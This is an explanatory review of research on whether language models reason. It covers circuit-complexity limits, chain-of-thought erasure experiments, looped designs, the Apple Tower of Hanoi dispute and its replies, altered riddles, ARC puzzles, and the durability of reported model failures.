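Even for a problem inside TC0, the format of the chain matters. Take parity on the input 1101. An obvious chain would go along the digits and write whether the count so far is odd (O) or even (E), giving O, E, E, O. But the model would have to find its place in the input at every step. The chain that Kraus and colleagues designed avoids this:

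1. The model writes E, because zero is even.
2. It compares the number of letters written with the number of 1s in the input. As long as the first number is not larger than the second, it writes the opposite of its last letter. The input has three 1s, so it adds O, E and O.
3. It has now written four letters, E O E O. Four is more than three, so it writes a separator and copies its last letter, O, as the answer: the number of 1s is odd.

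The model never has to know which digit it has reached. It only compares two counts and looks at its last letter.

Kraus and colleagues then trained small six-layer transformers on problems of up to 30 items and tested them on problems up to twice as long. Models trained on the revised chain format handled parity at double the training length, while those trained on an ordinary chain failed. On shuffles of five objects, models given only signposts handled problems up to about 1.7 times the training length, and logging changes as well improved the results further. Three existing open models with 7 to 70 billion weights also generally did better on such problems when the worked examples in the prompt used numbers as signposts. Kraus and colleagues note that it is often unclear how to log changes of value in real-world problems, which are not laid out as a tape with cells.

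### Erasing the chain

If a problem needs more dependent steps than one pass allows, a model that has learned to solve it with a chain should fail without that chain's contents. A theorem by He and colleagues formalizes this. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that TC0 circuits can reach on random inputs. If the model's chain is replaced with text that does not depend on what the model wrote, such as filler tokens, its accuracy cannot exceed that ceiling.

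The main test uses the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Given a random list of n of these, the model has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as applying them all in order, so guessing succeeds one time in 60. On long lists, a transformer without written steps can do no better than guessing. This result must also depend on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ, since proving it unconditionally would prove the conjecture.

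Small four-layer transformers that learned to write the running result answered correctly for lists of every length up to 128 rearrangements. When He and colleagues replaced the written results with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). Accuracy fell just as far in models trained further with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer.

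The fall does not prove that the task needs a chain, because it also occurred with families of rearrangements that a fixed number of rounds can handle. Presumably the models had learned to read the answer off the chain and had no other method. Better evidence comes from models that He and colleagues trained to answer without a chain. Models with two layers could follow the first 8 or so rearrangements in a list, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. They failed beyond those points, even though the training had given them the correct running result at every position.

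Training also limited what the models could do. Models trained to write only every second result, or fewer, stayed at chance, although a four-layer network can combine many more than two rearrangements in one pass. A much larger model showed a similar weakness when He and colleagues gave it the same task as a story about rotating an object. With four rotations, Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, was right 62% of the time with its full chain and at most 3% of the time without it. The small eight-layer network could follow far more than four rotations, so a shortage of layers cannot explain this failure. The larger model had not learned to do the task in a single pass. With more than eight rotations, it got at most 7.5% right even with its full chain.

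He and colleagues also erased the chains of four open reasoning models on mathematics problems. This lowered the models' scores by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, and lowered Qwen3-32B's score on the 2024 AIME by 82 points. Shuffling the sentences of a chain made almost no difference, apparently because the model could still find the sentence that stated the answer. Nobody knows the ceilings of these benchmarks, so the results show how much these models depend on their chains, but not whether the problems could be solved without one.

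### From the theorems to "transformers cannot reason"

The theorem about TC0 applies only to a transformer that answers without writing anything first. It therefore does not show that transformers cannot reason, even if reasoning requires carrying results forward through many steps on long inputs. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before answering, and other theorems show that transformers can do this kind of computation with enough written steps. Those theorems do not show that any existing model reasons, because the right weights may exist without training ever finding them.

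The limit also concerns inputs of unbounded length. Kolaitis and Sengupta make this assumption to compare transformers with other models of computation, but they note that real models have a maximum, such as 256,000 tokens. Merging in pairs would handle that many shuffles in 18 rounds, and large models have dozens of layers. The theorem therefore does not rule out that a model could track five objects through every list short enough for it to read. The theorem is also about solving every instance. He and colleagues point out that for some problems outside TC0, a circuit of fixed depth may still succeed on nearly all inputs.

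The theorem about learning is closer to what sceptics mean when they say that models do not really acquire procedures. It fits the long series of experiments Kraus and colleagues cite, in which accuracy dropped sharply as problems got longer. But the theorem describes an idealised learner with a particular preference for simple solutions, and the lack of a guarantee does not mean that training must fail. Kraus and colleagues' own models improved greatly when only the format of the chain changed, which would be strange if the architecture could not carry out a procedure.

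The theorems matter even less for a system that combines a model with tools. A model that can run programs can track a million shuffles by writing a few lines of code, so the architecture limits only whether the model can write the program and report its output. External memory can also help, as it did for the very small model in Mohsenvand's experiment with long sums.

People have similar limits. Hardly anyone can multiply two 20-digit numbers without paper, and nobody concludes from this that people cannot reason. But a person without paper can still think for longer about a longer list of shuffles, and usually fails because of limited memory or attention. A transformer that isn't allowed to write out steps has the same number of rounds of computation for every problem, even when its input contains all the information it needs.

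### Looped and latent-step designs

Some newer designs remove this difference. A looped transformer sends its output vectors back through the same layers, as many times as the problem requires, before it produces any text. Other designs, such as Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), feed the last layer's vector back in where the next token would normally go. Researchers call both approaches latent thought, because the intermediate results stay inside the network.

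*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) represents a computation as a diagram in which arrows lead from each operation to the operations that use its result. A chain of thought can work through the diagram one operation at a time, so the number of written steps grows with the number of operations. A looped model can carry out all operations at the same level together, so the number of loops grows with the number of levels, or depth. Merging 1,024 shuffles in pairs takes 1,023 operations but has a depth of only ten, so a looped model could do it in about ten loops, while a chain would need about a thousand steps.

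More generally, Xu and Sato proved that about log n loops are enough for every problem in TC1, which contains all of NC1, including the five-object problem, while about log n written steps never go beyond TC0. The comparison allows a different network for each input length, and the looped network may need to be much wider because it must hold many intermediate results at once. Written chains have a different advantage, which comes from drawing tokens at random. Xu and Sato showed that this lets a model estimate the number of solutions to some problems for which a deterministic looped model could not feasibly compute the exact number.

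He and colleagues add that a looped or latent-step model with a fixed number of repetitions has the same limits as a single pass. Repetition helps with arbitrarily long dependent computations only if the number of repetitions grows with the input. A model that worked this way could solve problems that an ordinary transformer can't solve in a single pass, and it would leave no written steps for people to read.

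## Carrying out a known procedure: the Tower of Hanoi dispute

A transformer with enough written steps can in principle carry out any procedure, but training may not produce a model that does so. The best-known test uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs. The player has to move the whole stack from the first peg to the third, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move N discs, the player moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to the third peg, and then moves the other N − 1 on top of it. The number of moves is therefore M(N) = 2M(N − 1) + 1, which equals 2^N − 1. Three discs take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

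Reasoning models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with a few discs in 2025, but *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) reported that the models' accuracy fell to almost zero as discs were added. The paper set off a dispute that soon reached the newspapers. Some readers took it as proof that language models do not reason, while others blamed the design of the experiments.

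### The Apple experiments

Shojaee and colleagues preferred puzzles to mathematics exams because they could make a puzzle larger without changing its rules, and because models may have seen exam problems in training. They used three puzzles besides the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a single row must swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over one piece of the other colour. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks in the fewest moves. A simulator checked every move, and any solution with an illegal move counted as wrong.

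The reasoning models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model distilled from R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings. For comparison, the group also ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking and DeepSeek-V3, R1's non-reasoning counterpart. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

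On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and on the hardest puzzles both kinds scored close to zero. The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles got harder, but shorter ones near the point where their accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left.

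In a further test, the prompt included the algorithm for solving the Tower of Hanoi, but the models still failed at about the same number of discs. Shojaee and colleagues considered this significant because following a method should take much less computation than discovering one.

The first wrong move also came at odd points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but failed before the 50th with twelve. In River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 trips, it went wrong after about four.

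### Impossible puzzles and requests for a program

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) was the most widely shared reply. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of it. The Decoder reports that Lawsen meant it as a joke and was surprised that so many people took it seriously. The paper's first version contained errors, some of which he later corrected, but several of its objections deserved an answer.

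The clearest problem concerns River Crossing. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the original experiments included such cases and counted them as failures. Shojaee and colleagues use five pairs or fewer in their revised paper, and reply that their main finding stands because the models already failed with three pairs. Lawsen also noticed that the Blocks World prompt demanded the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a valid one, although the simulator accepted any valid solution.

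Lawsen's other main objection was that models cut their answers short because the full list of moves would be too long. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". He therefore asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate.

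Those programs show that the models could state the method, but they are weak evidence of reasoning because the program is a standard exercise that probably appears many times in the training data. Shojaee and colleagues make a similar point, comparing the request to a student asking to use software in an integration exam. The comparison is fair if the question is about the model alone. But the researcher Lawrence Chan, quoted by The Decoder, asks why a debate about general AI should consider only the language model when even ChatGPT gives it a tool for running code.

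### What output limits and small errors can explain

Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens. The table shows how long the answers would be, and how often a model would get every move right if its errors were independent and equally likely at each move.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
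| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Practically zero | 1.7% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Practically zero | 0.03% |

A complete answer fits within the 64,000-token limit for up to 12 discs, so the limit cannot explain failures at eight. Writing out every move for eight discs twice, once in the chain of thought and once in the answer, would take only about 5,000 tokens. In the corrected version, Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how many tokens they can use.

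Small errors in individual moves explain much more of the apparent collapse. An extra disc slightly more than doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of getting them all right. A model that succeeds 80% of the time at one size would succeed about 64% of the time with one more disc, then 41%, 17% and 3%. On a graph of success rate against number of discs, this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model is no worse at any single move.

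DeepSeek-R1, for example, solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight discs, which corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move. At that accuracy, it should solve about 3% of those with nine discs, and the chance of failing all 25 attempts would be more than 40%. R1's collapse at nine discs therefore needs no special explanation.

To test whether random draws caused the collapse, Shojaee and colleagues had the software pick R1's most probable token every time. R1 then collapsed at eight discs instead of nine. This is good evidence that unlucky draws were not the main cause, but a small error inside the network can also make the wrong token the most probable one.

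A constant error rate does not explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions went wrong sooner with twelve discs than with ten, which should not happen if the chance of a mistake is the same at every move. Occasional slips also don't explain the failures on River Crossing, since a model with 99% accuracy per trip would complete 11 trips about 90% of the time. On that puzzle, the models seem to have had trouble finding a solution at all.

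### Shorter stages and solvable rivers

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated the two most disputed tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each version ten times. To avoid long answers, they split the Tower of Hanoi into stages. At each stage, the model received the current position and wrote only the next few moves. It still failed consistently with about eight or more discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and had trouble with as few as four discs. They often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

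Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the models failed because of a real weakness, not just because they had too little room to write. Their test is evidence against output length as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out an accumulation of small errors, because a wrong move in any stage still ruined the attempt. The copies that got stuck in loops are better evidence of a deeper problem, since they broke no rules but still failed to follow the method.

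The River Crossing results were very different. When the researchers used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two-person boats, including the three-pair puzzle that the models Apple tested had failed to solve. With a four-person boat, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs, which take nearly 200 trips. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

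The result for 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds. With four seats, one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, so that every actor is always with their own agent. This takes 99 trips over and 98 back. The model only has to repeat a simple pattern and remember which pair is next, whereas in the Tower of Hanoi it has to track every disc. Still, completing the list shows that a model has no general inability to write out a couple of hundred correct steps.

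### Failures of reasoning and failures of execution

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) distinguish planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). They argue that the models Apple tested had the right plan for the Tower of Hanoi, since they followed it for many moves before going wrong. On this view, supplying the algorithm did not help because the models already had a method.

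Shojaee and colleagues reply that supplying an algorithm didn't help in Checker Jumping either, although that puzzle is less familiar. But the algorithm they supplied tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends. A model following that algorithm still has to search for the solution, so the test doesn't measure execution alone.

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that does. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each word in a set of common five-letter words. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Without a chain of thought, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first word, but within 15 turns the chance that it had made no mistakes fell below 50%.

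Each error made later errors more likely. Models became less accurate as the task went on, and when the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Larger models had the same weakness, but reasoning models did not. When the models had to handle many words in one turn, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage even four steps without a chain of thought, while R1 managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

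Differences this large can come from small changes in accuracy. If errors are independent, the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success is

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

where p is its accuracy per step. This gives 69 steps at 99%, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. A gain of less than one percentage point can make a task possible that is ten times as long.

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) trace the errors to attention. At each step of a repetitive task, a model should use only a few earlier tokens, but they suggest that it also takes in a little information from irrelevant ones. These small errors build up until the model produces a wrong token. Their version of the Tower of Hanoi had ten discs with random labels, and the prompt explained how to find which disc to move from the position of the last 1 in the move's binary number. For example,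 move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. The models no longer had to work out a strategy, yet their accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves increased.

Raju and Netrapalli found that the formula for independent errors fitted the results badly. Theirs has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and a number q that reflects how many kinds of error are likely. When q is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c is

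a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

With r = 0.0001, for example, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. Accuracy stays high at first, then drops steeply, with no change in how the model works. The formula fitted most of their results on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The fit makes their explanation plausible but does not prove it, since other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

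The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where the formula failed completely. The formula worked again when the prompt prescribed a method, and Raju and Netrapalli suspect that without one the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, noise alone doesn't explain the failure, because the model was not carrying out a single procedure.

If the errors are mostly random slips, a system can correct them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, more than a million moves, without a mistake. Each call to a model handles a single move. For each move, the software discards replies that look unreliable and counts the rest as votes until one answer leads by a set number. Suppose each vote is independently right 99% of the time and, in the worst case, all the wrong votes agree. Requiring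 a lead of four votes then cuts the error rate to about one in 96 million per move, which gives a 99% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Voting would not help if the models lacked the method, since most of the votes would then be wrong.

A model that makes one mistake in every hundred moves fails by the standard of a pocket calculator, whatever the cause. But it may still have the right method, just as a person can lose track while dictating 255 moves from memory and still know how the puzzle works. The Tower of Hanoi evidence points mainly to faulty execution, with some signs of inconsistent methods. The failures in River Crossing look more like failures of planning, although Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show them on the smallest puzzles.

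### Tests of newer models

Some models stopped before they made a mistake. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tested six models on up to 12 discs and counted failures in which the model abandoned the puzzle and wrote that it was too long, although it had enough tokens. These made up 73% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66% of DeepSeek-R1's, two of the models Apple had used. This probably explains much of the drop in effort that Shojaee and colleagues saw near the point of collapse.

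For the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was only 11%, and most of its failures were wrong attempts. When Igbinedion and colleagues trained a model further on solutions that showed no such giving up, the behaviour fell by more than half. Giving up therefore seems to depend on how developers train a model, not on a fixed limit of the architecture.

Models released in late 2025 still failed on larger puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. At the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, every model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 collapsed. GPT-5 Pro was among those that collapsed, yet it did best of the six on logic problems with many true-or-false variables, so success on one kind of puzzle did not reliably predict success on another.

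Utsho and colleagues argue that accuracy would decline gradually if the models were really reasoning, and that an abrupt drop suggests pattern matching. But their own arithmetic shows that small errors compound over a long solution and can produce a sharp collapse. This would happen even if the model used the right method throughout, which undermines the test.

Newer models do better at Blocks World. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro succeed on block-stacking problems. The number of tokens Gemini 3.0 Pro used grew in proportion to the number of steps, as we would expect if it worked through the steps one at a time.

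Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong". He blamed a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. The findings of Igbinedion and colleagues make this a plausible explanation for models giving up early, but neither they nor Utsho and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 or anything later. Kambhampati thinks Apple found a limit on how many steps a model's training equips it to follow, and that newer models have raised this limit unevenly, in most cases without learning the algorithm.

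Independent tests of GPT-5.5 and its successors on these puzzles would help decide between them. A model whose errors are independent would need to get about 99.98% of its moves right to solve the 12-disc Tower of Hanoi half the time. The leading models' results in Mohsenvand's arithmetic tests suggest such accuracy is achievable, though even these models made mistakes on the longest sums.

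## Transfer to altered and unfamiliar problems

A long puzzle tests both whether a model has the right method and how many steps it can take without a mistake. Researchers can test mainly for the method by keeping the problem short and changing its details, as Kambhampati's group did when it disguised the names in its block-stacking problems.

### The logic of the altered-problem test

In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. He failed when a psychologist had people ask him questions whose answers they didn't know. Hans had been watching the questioners, who unwittingly showed him when to stop. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell treats the horse as a warning about tests of AI and explains how researchers could adapt methods psychologists use to study babies and animals.

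An experimenter can change an irrelevant detail in a problem, such as a name, and see whether a language model still gets the answer right. The experimenter can also change the one detail the answer depends on and see whether the model's answer changes with it.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested whether irrelevant changes to grade-school word problems affected models' accuracy. They turned 100 problems from the GSM8K set into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Every model they tested did worse when the numbers changed. They also added clauses that had no bearing on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses lowered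 accuracy by up to 65%, though o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost far less than the weakest models. All these models are now obsolete, and because the problems have been public for two years, a good score from a newer model would prove less than it would have in 2024.

A riddle about a cowboy shows what happens when the crucial detail changes. A cowboy rides into town on Friday, spends three days there and rides out on Friday. How can that be? Three days after Friday is Monday, so "Friday" can't mean the day both times. The usual answer is that Friday is the name of the horse.

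Now suppose the cowboy rides out on Monday. Monday is three days after Friday, so a solver who counts the days will see that the story makes sense without a trick. One who recognises the riddle and recalls its answer will still say that Friday is a horse. Because that is the right answer to the original riddle, the mistake suggests the solver recalled the answer instead of counting.

### Riddles without a trick

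In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) built 30 such pairs, each with a riddle from the internet and a version without the trick. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every item ten times. The researchers also gave 100 people six items each.

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models (average) | 84.9% correct | 50.7% correct |
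| People | 50.5% correct | 80.5% correct |

Across both kinds of item, the models scored 68% and the people 66%, so the combined scores alone would have hidden the difference between them. On the altered riddles, the models looked for a trick about half the time, while people did so 12% of the time. This caused about 91% of the models' mistakes on those riddles.

Fascendini and colleagues tested whether memory was responsible by giving each model the first 40% of every genuine riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced as many as 43% of the riddles almost exactly. Models were more likely to solve a riddle they had memorised, but less likely to solve its altered version. The retrieval hypothesis predicts this pattern, which is hard to explain if the models worked out each answer afresh.

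The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, while the models had probably seen the originals. A person who knew the cowboy riddle well might also answer without thinking that Friday is a horse. The wording may mislead too, since a question like "How is this possible?" suggests that something needs explaining, but people saw the same wording and usually weren't misled.

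A more serious limitation is that every model answered with extended thinking switched off and gave only a one-sentence explanation. The experiment therefore tested the models' quick answers, not what they could do with a long chain of thought. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91% of all items right and usually noticed when there was no trick, so whatever misled the other models does not affect every language model equally.

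### Everyday logic

Long chains of thought can bring a different problem. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, studied inferences on which textbook logic and ordinary speech disagree. They wrote 200 problems, 20 for each of ten patterns, and asked models whether the conclusion followed from the premise. These four examples cover the possible combinations:

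| Inference | Valid in standard logic | Acceptable in everyday speech |
|---|---|---|
| It is raining, and rain makes the ground wet. So the ground is wet. | Yes | Yes |
| You must tell the truth. So you must tell the truth or lie. | Yes | No |
| You may have cake or fruit. So you may have cake. | No | Yes |
| It is raining. So it is raining and cold. | No | No |

The second inference is valid because anyone who tells the truth does one of the two things in "tell the truth or lie". Most people reject it because it sounds like permission to lie. The third is invalid in standard logic, where "you may have cake or fruit" means only that at least one of them is allowed, but in ordinary speech it means that you may choose either one.

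Four open-weight reasoning models did nearly perfectly when logic and everyday speech agreed. When the two conflicted, the models tended to give the logical answer. For example, they almost always answered that "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside" follows from the fact that 2 + 2 is not 5. Logicians accept this because a conditional with a false first half counts as true, but hardly anyone would say it in conversation. Ordinary models told to think step by step often came closer to everyday judgement, even when they shared a base model with a reasoning model. Those pairs had the same architecture, so training must account for much of the difference.

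Ozeki and colleagues describe this as a weakness, and it is one for a chatbot that has to understand what people mean, but it is poor evidence against reasoning. A model that accepts the inference about the blue car is applying a rule regardless of content, which sceptics say models cannot do. The models failed to identify which standard the question called for. When the prompt asked them to use common sense, their answers shifted, but the two OpenAI models still followed logic about as often as everyday judgement.

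### Analogy puzzles and the ARC benchmarks

Riddles and logic problems have familiar forms, so some researchers prefer puzzles that no model is likely to have seen. The best known come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the computer scientist François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids with coloured cells, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid.

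For several years these puzzles were very hard for AI. A 2024 competition offered $600,000 for a program that could solve 85% of a secret set, and the winner solved about 54%. Soon afterwards, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on a comparable set, or 88% with more computation. People average 64% on a somewhat easier set. The original benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, therefore no longer separates people from the best models. Its makers have since released a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. AI companies routinely report scores on these benchmarks when they launch a model.

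A correct grid does not show which rule the solver used. A group at the Santa Fe Institute investigated this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles about 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) reported that people did much better than GPT-4 on these puzzles. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reported that o3 solved 77% of them when given the grids as numbers, compared with 73% for people.

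Beger and colleagues also had the models state the rule they had used, and judged whether it was the one the puzzle's designers intended. In one puzzle, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. That rule fits the examples, but it fails if someone changes the objects' sizes or the arbitrary numbers assigned to the colours.

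About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. A model may not have followed the rule it stated, but the stated rule matched the grid in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked. The gap between o3 and people is less certain, because the researchers could not classify the rules behind another 19% or so of people's correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, people would have used such rules about as often as o3. People also saw coloured pictures, so they had no numbers to sort. Still, people wrote about objects and shapes far more often than the models did, while the models wrote more about cells, rows and values.

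When the models received pictures instead of numbers, the gap reversed, and they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. With tools, o3 stated the rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%, so its score underestimated how often it understood the rule.

A larger set of new puzzles gives a better idea of how consistently models apply a rule. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 ConceptARC puzzles with ten test grids each. The best of the open-weight models they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It scored 83% on finding the centre of something but only 33% on counting. Every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

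Mondorf and colleagues rightly take this as a sign of inconsistency, but the figure also counts partly in the models' favour. If a model had a 63% chance on every grid regardless of the puzzle, it would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. A share of nearly 24% means that the model has found a rule that works every time for some puzzles but not for others. Inside the models, puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, also produced similar vectors, even when their rules and settings differed greatly. The vectors grouped much less by the concepts the puzzles were about. The models seem to have formed abstractions, though not always the ones the designers intended.

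### People match patterns too

Most altered-problem tests assume that people would pass. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) tested this assumption by giving 433 short questions about everyday situations to 142 people and 46 models. In a typical question, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the respondent must say whether the painting is now north or south of Ali. The answer is north, because turning around does not move the painting.

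People got only 71% of the questions right. They did better when the object to the north was a city than when it was a painting, although the answer is the same. In another question, some coffee is on a table and Ali turns on the stove. Asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder, 79% of people correctly chose colder. When the question used stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% chose colder.

The models had trouble with many of the questions that people found hard. Gemma 4 12B's answers most resembled people's, and its accuracy correlated with human accuracy at 0.89 across question types. Carelessness does not explain the human mistakes. When people in a second group were shown their missed questions again, they tended to repeat their mistakes, and some wrote justifications for them.

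Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the cause in the models' attention heads, the units within each layer that carry out attention separately from one another. They replaced each head's output on one sentence with its output on a slightly different sentence, and measured how much the model's answer changed. Some heads mattered most when "north" became "south", which changes the correct answer. Others, which the researchers called content-sensitive, mattered most when "painting" became "mountain", which should make no difference.

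Switching off the most content-sensitive attention heads quickly made Gemma's answers less like people's. Switching off the heads that tracked relations such as "north of" had less effect than switching off heads at random. The same pattern held across 15 models, for both accuracy and resemblance to people's answers. The models represented the abstract relations, but their answers to these questions depended more on the particular objects.

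Some of the human mistakes may be sensible readings of an odd text. People who read that Ali turns on the stove next to a stew may assume the writer forgot to say the stew is on the stove. This would explain why coffee is different, since fewer people make coffee in a pan. But these readers are filling the gap with what they know about stews, so their answers still depend on the content.

If people match patterns most of the time, sensitivity to irrelevant detail cannot by itself show that a system does not reason, because the same argument would show that people don't reason either. It would also be misleading to ask whether a model as a whole reasons or matches patterns, since people do both. They answer most questions from familiarity, but they can also stop, notice that a painting does not move when someone turns around, and correct themselves. For formal problems they use diagrams, or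 pen and paper. The important questions are whether a model can also apply a rule when the familiar answer is wrong, and how reliably it detects that it needs to.

On the everyday questions, the strongest models could often do so. GPT-5.2 got 87% right and DeepSeek-R1 90%, well above the human average. Their answers resembled people's less because they avoided common human mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan doubt that these models use more abstract representations than the others, and suggest that training taught them to form abstractions better suited to each task. The researchers did not examine those models' inner workings, so this explanation remains a guess.

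Similar mistakes do not prove a similar mechanism, because language models learn from text that people wrote and could pick up human errors without sharing the process that causes them. The experiments on attention heads are evidence only about models, since nobody can switch off the corresponding parts of a person. The resemblance also depends on the task. People and models erred in opposite directions on the altered riddles.

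### How long findings about failures last

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) classifies reported failures by the kind of reasoning involved (intuitive, formal or about acting in the physical world) and by the kind of failure. A "fundamental" failure comes from the architecture or training and affects many tasks. A "limitation" affects one area, such as understanding what other people believe. A model has a "robustness" problem when it succeeds on a task but fails after a minor change to it, as with the altered riddles.

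One failure can belong to more than one type. In some tests, a model must predict what a person will expect to find in a mislabeled box. According to Song and colleagues, GPT-4 struggled with such questions, while later models such as o1-mini could solve many standard versions but still made mistakes when the questions were changed slightly. The survey counts weak abstract reasoning, and the tendency to stick to a learned pattern when the rules change, among the fundamental failures. It cites research that attributes them to attention spreading over irrelevant text and to training on next-token prediction.

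Anyone who calls a failure fundamental to an architecture is predicting that later models with that architecture will share it. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) tested such predictions by repeating the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. They then fitted a trend to estimate how much of each original effect remained by the end of that period, and counted a finding as "expired" if a fifth or less was left.

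By this measure, 22 of the 50 findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, eight had persisted and three had strengthened. Five of the nine findings about reasoning had expired. The expired findings include failures to count the letters in a word, to do arithmetic in unusual number bases and to find a fact in the middle of a long text. Most of the findings that persisted or strengthened were about preferences and judgement, such as a model's tendency to favour its own output when it grades answers.

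Nine findings about reasoning are too few for a precise estimate, and a finding can count as expired even if some models still show the effect. Developers are also most likely to fix widely cited failures. Once thousands of web pages explain how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", a model can answer that question correctly without having become better at spelling. An expired finding therefore shows that most models no longer fail the old test, but only a new variation of the test can show whether the underlying weakness is gone.

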